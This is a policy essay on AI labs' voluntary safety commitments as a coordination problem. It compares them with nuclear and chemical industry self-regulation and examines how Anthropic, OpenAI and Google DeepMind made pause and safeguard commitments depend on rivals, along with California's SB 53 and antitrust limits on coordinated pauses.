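Both industries suffered when one company had an accident, but the nuclear utilities had more at stake. Under federal law, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. In 2004, each licence holder could owe up to $10 million a year, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). For chemical companies, the shared loss was mostly reputational. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think of the industry without changing how much it pollutes.

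The utilities also competed very little. Most sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighboring utility. Some of the safety work also paid for itself, because reliable plants produce more power.

Competition came later and doesn't seem to have harmed safety much. After states reformed their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data used for such research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The inspections, the insurer and the NRC had been in place for years before the sales, so these studies cannot show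 whether competing companies would have set up such a system themselves.

| | Chemical companies before 2002 | Nuclear utilities | AI labs under the 2023 pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage from one firm's accident** | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and accident costs | Shared reputation, perhaps new laws |
| **Competition** | Direct | Little at first | Direct |
| **Inspection** | Self-assessment, later peer review | Regular visits by outside experts | Mostly left to each lab |
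| **Penalty for poor safety** | Embarrassment | Higher premiums, lost jobs, shutdown | Bad publicity, possibly a deception case |

Like the nuclear utilities, AI labs are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and a disaster at one lab would probably bring regulation for all of them. But a smaller accident at one lab could help its rivals by driving customers to them. A lab that delays a model for safety work may also lose its lead, a risk that utilities did not face when they closed a reactor.

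Peer inspection would also be harder for AI labs. Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks studying how it trains its models. American officials faced the same problem when they considered a similar institute for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal drilling regulator, warned that companies might not want inspectors from their industry to see confidential technology. Labs would probably need independent inspectors instead, and those inspectors would have to keep up with systems that change much faster than reactors.

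### A safety institute for AI labs

An industry institute with government backing could supply much of what the 2023 pledges lacked. It could match the labs' salaries when hiring inspectors, as INPO matched the nuclear industry's, and so avoid the shortage of expertise at many public agencies. Its inspectors could check whether each lab had finished its safety tests before a launch, and tell the other labs the result without revealing how the model worked. A careful lab would then have much better reason to believe that its rivals were careful too. If the institute could also report a bad result to an agency with the power to stop the launch, breaking a pledge would carry a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable.

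Similarly, King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King also lists outside coercion and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes.

The government's part would be the hardest to arrange, because no American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The Frontier Model Forum could write stricter standards and hire inspectors without waiting for Congress, but it could do little about a lab that ignored them without an agency to back it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the official inquiry into the oil spill, admired INPO but called it a complement to government regulation, "not a substitute". An AI institute would also have to stay out of politics.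 Ellis told the same inquiry that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power, whereas the chemical industry's trade association both policed its members and lobbied for them.

A common objection is that established companies would use such a body to keep newcomers out. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO's inspectors, thinks the large utilities that control INPO have little wish to welcome new competitors. He adds that membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant can hardly get insurance without it. In AI, the chief executives of the leading labs could write the tests that a start-up has to pass. Even rules written in good faith could keep newcomers out, because a security rule that costs $50 million to follow is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a small company.

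Government could reduce this danger by approving the standards itself, hearing appeals and exempting models below a certain level of capability. Some barrier to entry would remain, because government could not safely exempt a newcomer with a dangerous model when one careless lab can restart a race to cut back on safety. The nuclear industry offers little evidence of how much that barrier would matter, because its expansion in the United States stopped for about three decades after Three Mile Island, leaving few newcomers for INPO to exclude.

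## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The White House pledges of July 2023 set no level of danger at which a lab had to stop. Two months later, Anthropic published a policy that set one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish one by a common deadline. These documents are more precise than the White House pledges, but by April 2025 the policies of all three leading labs included wording that lets their precautions depend on how careful their rivals are.

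### What would have stopped Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and put its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities each time it increased a model's effective computing power fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model reached level 3 before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training or delay release until they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

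The first version of Anthropic's policy depended very little on what rivals did. It had one exception, for an extreme emergency. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe looked imminent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions to help with the defence. It would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. An ordinary competitor that skipped its tests fell far short of this condition, so Anthropic had promised to pause even if OpenAI pressed ahead, accepting the risk of ending up with 0 in the two-lab table.

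In 2026, Anthropic explained that it had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. It also hoped that crossing a danger level would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself, then use its evidence to argue that they should act too. It knew that it probably could not manage the strictest safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

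Anthropic's rules were specific enough that the company could tell when it had broken them. After the first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small failures, but the White House pledges set no dates, so nobody could have found a three-day delay under them. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work.

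The policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic built. To meet the level 3 rules, the company developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The claim that the policy prompted this work is Anthropic's own, but it is believable, since such filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

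Anthropic began loosening its safety policy well before 2026. In October 2024, it replaced its preset tests with a general duty to make the case that a model was far enough from a danger level. A footnote in that version also widened an earlier exception from a rogue state to any frontier competitor. If another leading developer reached a danger level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

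Anthropic then made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, the month it activated level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters.

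### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which came with an appendix of promises about competitors. The company has kept this design through several smaller revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic will not commit to being the only company that follows the industry list.

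Anthropic's main reason for making its safety policy depend on what rivals do is the same fear that drives a safety race. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

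Testing had also turned out to be less decisive than Anthropic expected. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the policy's upper levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

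GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic admitted that a model had reached a higher danger level, it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The timing makes this easy to believe. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

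| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A very dangerous model is ready before its safeguards** | Pause training or hold back release | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals are demonstrably careful |
| **A competitor is careless** | No change, short of a global emergency | No duty to delay |
| **Protections already in place against weapons misuse** | Level 3 safeguards still to be built | Keep or strengthen them, whatever rivals do |
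| **Safeguards for the most advanced models** | Define them later, then require them | Recommend them to the whole industry |

The new rules on delay apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

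Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or is close to having them, can make the same strong argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions before continuing. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This makes the race to the top a written rule, though only for safeguards that meet this cost condition.

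Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are each a few months away from a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the rule for leaders does not apply. If OpenAI and Google both publish convincing evidence of safety, Anthropic has to match them. But if Google does so and OpenAI publishes too little for anyone to judge its safety, Anthropic may continue. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race with one secretive competitor, which is when a lab feels the strongest pressure to hurry.

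Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the rules do not cover, and in April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it was free to do so. That November, it announced a delay to its next model, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is thin evidence, but it suggests that restraint does not always hurt a lab as much as its managers fear. Still, rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause, because it has not committed to doing so in these cases.

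The two lists also show how much Anthropic's safety policy now depends on other developers. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' goals, and reports with outside review. These plans would take a lot of work, but they do not require Anthropic to reach a particular level of safety before it continues.

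The industry list includes a good argument for coordination. Labs bound by credible common rules would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so each could meet the recommended standard with less security. That would raise the value of joint care above 3 in the payoff table.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic counts the threshold for a highly capable model as met if AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two without much help from AI, or if it expects them to. Automation must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speed-up. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest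 released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already looked at the question with access to Anthropic's private data. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If a duty to stop training had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, Anthropic would have had a financial reason to dispute the figure.

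These events give some support to GovAI's point about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was sure that any current model met it. A critic could reply that Anthropic found it easy to be candid because the declaration no longer stopped anything. Both points are probably right. Whether Anthropic must now delay anything seems to depend mainly on its evidence about its competitors. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

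Outsiders can't fully check the decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating the forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic justified redactions by saying they removed information that could speed up other developers. Armstrong and colleagues' worry about openness applies here, since the figures a rival would need to verify the pledge could also help it race.

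The most damaging criticism comes from Mowshowitz, who argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer, for example, might have joined Anthropic in 2024 partly because it had promised to pause. Amodei's account of the race to the top depends on such people. If a lab can drop a responsible practice after recruits join, future recruits should give its promises less weight, and competitors then have less reason to match them.

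Mowshowitz also thinks flexibility is the basic principle of the new policy, so he gives its exact wording less weight than he normally would. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but he doubts that they are enough.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it changed the policy openly, explained why, and made the change before the old rules would have required a pause it could not sustain. That is a good defence against a charge of cheating. But it doesn't help a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise, because the promise lasted only until keeping it looked likely to become very expensive.

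### OpenAI's two promises about rivals

OpenAI had made a much more generous promise about rivals in its charter of April 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values was close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

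A believable promise of this kind could do a lot to slow a race because it lowers enmity, the e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If teams consider a rival's success only 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, e falls to 0.4. The safety level is then 2/(0.4 × 5), or 1, which means every team takes full precautions.

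OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies for its help, and a lab that considers itself the most careful will seldom find another careful enough to deserve it. OpenAI would also have to stop competing just when winning seemed most valuable. The rival would have to show OpenAI how close it was to success, which few companies would want to do. The charter doesn't cover a careless rival that gets close, which is the case most likely to make a careful lab hurry.

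OpenAI dealt with careless rivals in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. The first version, from December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels. A model with high capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development.

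The second version also lets OpenAI change its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was a focus of criticism of the new framework.

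The conditions are better than the criticism might suggest, because a lab that has to announce a change can't quietly lower its standards. But together they offer less protection than each seems to offer on its own. Suppose several labs have safeguards at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a careless company releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2. A lab that drops to 3 is still more protective than that company. It may also conclude that it adds little risk, since anyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it elsewhere. If the other labs reason the same way, they all move from 8 towards 3, and a user who fails to get past one lab's safeguards has several other weak ones to try.

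When a competitor's conduct is unknown, OpenAI's policy favours caution and Anthropic's favours going ahead. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay a highly capable model only if it can show that it leads or that its close rivals are careful. This difference matters in an assurance game because, if every lab used Anthropic's rule and waited for good evidence about the others, they could all rush even though each would have been willing to stop.

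The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its rule applies to more extreme models and to more demanding safeguards that it has yet to build. At the lower threshold, where a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its present protections even if rivals are careless. OpenAI's clause allows an adjustment at that threshold.

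### Google DeepMind's recommendations to the field

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and recommends security levels and release controls for each.

In the February 2025 version, the company explained that some of these measures have much less social value if other developers of equally capable models do not use them. It recommended them to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. It also assumed coordinated action across the field when it recommended security levels.

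There is a good practical argument for making safety policies depend on what rivals do. If Google spends heavily to keep spies from stealing a model, but the spies can steal an equally powerful one from a competitor, Google has protected its property without protecting the public much. The argument is weaker for precautions that work even if rivals don't take them, such as a test that stops Google's model from leaking users' data or misleading its developers.

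Google's wording is also the vaguest of the three. OpenAI named the event that would let it adjust and the conditions it would have to meet, and Anthropic later described the situations in which it would have to delay. Google did not specify how many organisations must follow it, what counts as a similar protocol, or whether it would announce that it had stopped waiting. A competitor could not tell from the document what it would have to do to secure Google's cooperation.

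### One deadline for twenty companies

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France, along with most of the leading American labs. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

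The signatories would set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce the risk enough. The pledge made no exception for a careless rival, although companies could take the wider context into account when setting their thresholds.

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework by the deadline or soon after: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count includes xAI even though it had only a draft in February. The eight that had published nothing were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

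Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the deadline could have led to at most nine new ones, and it probably led to several. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. There is no comparable evidence that the White House pledges had an effect. A fixed date made it easy for outsiders to ask whether a company had published its framework, and each company could see that its competitors faced the same question.

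The twelve documents have a similar design. Most companies identify a few severe dangers, usually including biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. They promise to test for those abilities, protect the weights of dangerous models and restrict the models' release until safeguards are ready. Several companies also consider AI that could automate AI research.

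The twelve companies' safety policies are similar mostly in outline. Stelling and colleagues scored them between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so every lab could have improved substantially by copying the others. The companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The argument for coordination depends most on pauses, because pausing is the precaution that makes a lab fall behind its rivals.

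### Copying and loosening

Anthropic treats the spread of safety frameworks as a success for its original plan, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar" ones within months of its own. OpenAI took about three months and Google about eight. This timing is consistent with a race to the top, but both companies had other reasons to write such policies. The British government had asked the leading labs to publish policies on this subject before its AI summit in November 2023, and researchers outside Anthropic were promoting the same idea.

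The claim that some companies have added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's is more telling. A company can write a framework in a few months, but a filter has to run on every relevant request and sometimes annoys customers. If rivals added filters because Anthropic did, its example changed how their products work. They might also have added them because their own models were becoming dangerous, and Anthropic's announcement does not separate the two causes.

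The clauses on rivals spread over much the same period. Anthropic had its footnote in October 2024, Google its warning about adoption in February 2025, and OpenAI its adjustment clause in April 2025. The labs may have copied one another here too, since they read one another's policies. More likely, all three had noticed that they had each promised, or nearly promised, to fall behind if others refused to slow down.

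By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. The panel included researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who share the institute's concerns about AI risk. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release open models. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, which require a lot of judgement. They matter less for the finding on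 pauses, because anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies and see that the duty to pause has shrunk.

The index can't show why four companies moved in the same direction. Honest labs would also have revised their rules if they had learned more about how hard it is to test models, or if the government had lost interest in safety. But Anthropic gave other developers' behaviour as the main reason for its rewrite, and OpenAI's clause takes effect only when a rival is careless. By the labs' own account, then, fear of rivals influenced the wording of their pledges. The record is more encouraging on whether it also lowered the safeguards on their products, since Anthropic strengthened its filters even as it weakened its promise to pause.

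Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different kinds of precaution. Labs copied frameworks, tests and perhaps filters, which a company can adopt without falling behind, but added exceptions to the promises that might have forced them to stop. The race to the top appears to work up to roughly the point where a precaution would make a lab lose its competitive position.

A conditional promise may help rival labs coordinate at least as well as an unconditional one, because it could be easier to keep and therefore easier to believe. An unconditional promise to pause would have been of little use to rivals if they expected Anthropic to abandon it under pressure, as it eventually did. But conditional promises only work if each lab knows what evidence would satisfy the others and someone produces it. Anthropic's policy depends on competitors that "invest in legible demonstrations"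 of their safety, and so far no lab is obliged to provide them to the others.

### California gives the frameworks some legal force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made part of this system compulsory from January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally.

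A lab that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. In the penalty model, the fine is F, and the reporting rules raise q, the chance that someone notices a breach.

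The fine is small. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns $1 million in less than a day, and the leading labs earn it much faster. If a court found that a lab had lied about its safety work, the damage to its reputation with customers, staff and other governments would probably hurt it more than the fine.

A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A lab that wanted to skip a promised test could therefore remove the promise and explain why. California can enforce only a lab's current promises, even if the lab promised more in 2023. The law still helps rivals a little, because a lab now takes a legal risk if it drops a precaution secretly, and an open change gives the others a chance to respond.

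Labs also have some choice about which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 is separate from its scaling policy. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and uses its Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The two OpenAI documents can define catastrophic risk differently.

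The separation makes sense legally, since a company that risks a fine for every ambitious goal will set fewer of them. It also means that a lab's most demanding promises may be in the document the state is least able to enforce. SB 53 does not set a danger level at which a lab must stop, and it does not forbid clauses that loosen safeguards when a rival is careless. A lab could therefore write such a clause into its compliance framework and act on it without breaking the law.

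## What antitrust law lets rival labs agree on

Anthropic must delay its most capable models if its close rivals can show that they are careful, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. Both companies would have to guess less if the leading labs agreed on the level of danger at which they would all stop, but that agreement could be illegal in the United States.

### A plan for pausing together

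In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, worked out how labs could pause together when a test reveals a dangerous ability. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, uses their scheme to work out how far antitrust law would let labs go. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
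2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The labs resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose OpenAI finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If OpenAI stops alone, Anthropic and Google may overtake it, so it has a reason to test less carefully or keep quiet. Under the scheme, all three stop work on similar models and OpenAI keeps its place. The scheme also creates a bad incentive. A lab slightly behind loses less from a general pause than the leader does, so it might be too quick to report a failure.

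Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Labs could promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. They could sign a contract with one another to hire outside testers, tell the other labs if a model fails the tests, and pause. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test every lab's models and tell all the labs when to pause. Finally, a law could require labs to pause.

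Public pressure alone has a poor record. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which now grades the labs, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to the safety race, in which no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That is probably part of the reason, but some labs may have thought a pause unnecessary, and reassurance about rivals would not have changed their minds.

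### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on deals between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies do not conspire merely by watching one another and acting alike, so a lab that decides by itself to pause does not break section 1, even if its rivals notice and pause too.

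But an agreement can be informal. The Department of Justice looks for an "understanding or meeting of the minds", which executives can reach over dinner. In criminal cartel cases, it treats the agreement itself as the offence, so under that approach labs could break the law by agreeing to a pause even if they never carried it out.

The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Some kinds are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without considering their purpose or benefits. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

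The choice between the two tests often decides the case. Suppose three labs agree to charge at least $30 a month for a chatbot so that they can all afford safety research. That is price fixing, and a judge would find it illegal without considering how much safety research the money paid for. If the same labs agree on a common format for reporting test results, a judge would ask whether the format helps customers compare products or mainly keeps new companies out.

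The Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue the labs. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its loss, so a pause that cost subscribers $500 million could cost the labs $1.5 billion. A sympathetic president can't protect them from such claims. A private lawsuit already accuses four labs of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

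### Four kinds of pause

Felstead's analysis of the four versions comes out roughly as follows.

| Version | What ties the labs together | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate voluntary pauses** | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Shared auditor** | Separate contracts with one auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract between the labs | High, and possibly per se illegal |
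| **Legal requirement** | A statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

An agreement to pause is the most exposed to antitrust challenge because competitors would promise one another to stop developing and supplying products, which is on its face a restriction of output. The Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat output limits among competitors as per se illegal.

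The labs can take some hope from the same case, which concerned limits on televising college football. The court declined to apply the per se rule because sports teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. The comparison with sport is weak, though, because labs can plainly sell AI models without agreeing to pause. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, and no judge has ever ruled on a pause triggered by a failed AI test. But the labs could still lose under the rule of reason, which the court used to strike down the football restrictions.

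If the labs shared an auditor, they would sign nothing with one another. But Anthropic's contract with the auditor would still require it to stop work when OpenAI's model failed a test, so one company's result would reduce another's output. Felstead thinks the labs could make a respectable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion. A court would then have less reason to suspect the labs of choosing convenient moments to stop. It might still conclude that they were coordinating through a go-between, as cartels have long done.

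Conditional pledges are harder to classify under antitrust law. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. One company's statement about its own plans is not an agreement, but if OpenAI and Google published matching statements after private talks, a plaintiff could describe the three statements as an offer and two acceptances.

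A public offer can create legal risk even if nobody accepts it. The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition without proving a conspiracy, and it has used this power against companies that invited rivals to collude. In 2006, it settled a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had told a competitor on an investor call how they could end a price war. A safety pledge has a much better purpose than ending a price war, and the FTC might never treat one this way, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer a pledge that said less about what rivals should do in return.

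OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing with a careful rival, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the company also promised to assist that rival, under terms to be settled case by case. The rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one withdraws from the market.

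### A pause that works is easier to prosecute

The main difficulty, according to Felstead, is that the features that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement and what it said. For a pause to be credible, for example, Anthropic wants several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

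A written promise, inspections, and fines or expulsion all make sense if the aim is to prevent cheating. As in the penalty model, inspections raise the chance of being caught, and fines or expulsion raise the penalty. In court, the written promise would show that the labs had agreed, the inspection reports would show that they carried out the agreement, and the fines would show that they meant to enforce it.

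A lawyer could reduce the antitrust risk by removing the inspections, the fines and the duty to notify rivals. The labs would then have only separate statements that they hope to be careful, which rivals would have little reason to believe. The chemical industry's trade association had a milder form of this problem when antitrust law limited how far its members could punish one another.

Antitrust law poses much less difficulty when the promise doesn't restrict output. Labs could promise to run a particular test, let an inspector check that they ran it, and publish the result, while each still decided for itself what to release and when. Antitrust law therefore interferes most with a joint promise to restrict releases, which is the promise labs would lose the most by keeping and would least want to make alone.

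### Why safety may not be a defence

The labs would want to argue in court that they paused to prevent a catastrophe. An engineers' society tried a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and it argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

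The court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that an industry wanting an exception had to ask Congress for one. It therefore didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, so a different kind of benefit, such as a lower risk of disaster, may not count. A lab that says competition in AI has become too dangerous is making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

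One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition either. The expert said that the engineers' case arguably rules this out, that the agencies lack the expertise, and that allowing it for safety would invite companies to justify collusion with whatever social goal was popular at the time.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI differs in kind from engineering, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. A court might therefore be more willing to allow a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. But the difference is partly one of scale, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer.

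A lab might do better to argue that safety benefits competition. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, as Askell and colleagues noted, so companies have little to gain by competing on safety. Common tests could let buyers compare products and reward the careful lab, a benefit the rule of reason recognises. This is a good argument for shared standards but a much weaker one for a pause, which delays products that competition would have given buyers.

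Even a lab with a strong case might not want to argue it in court. Felstead points to the prospect of years of litigation, triple damages and class actions that follow the first suit. A company's chief lawyer may advise against a pause because of these risks alone.

### Common standards

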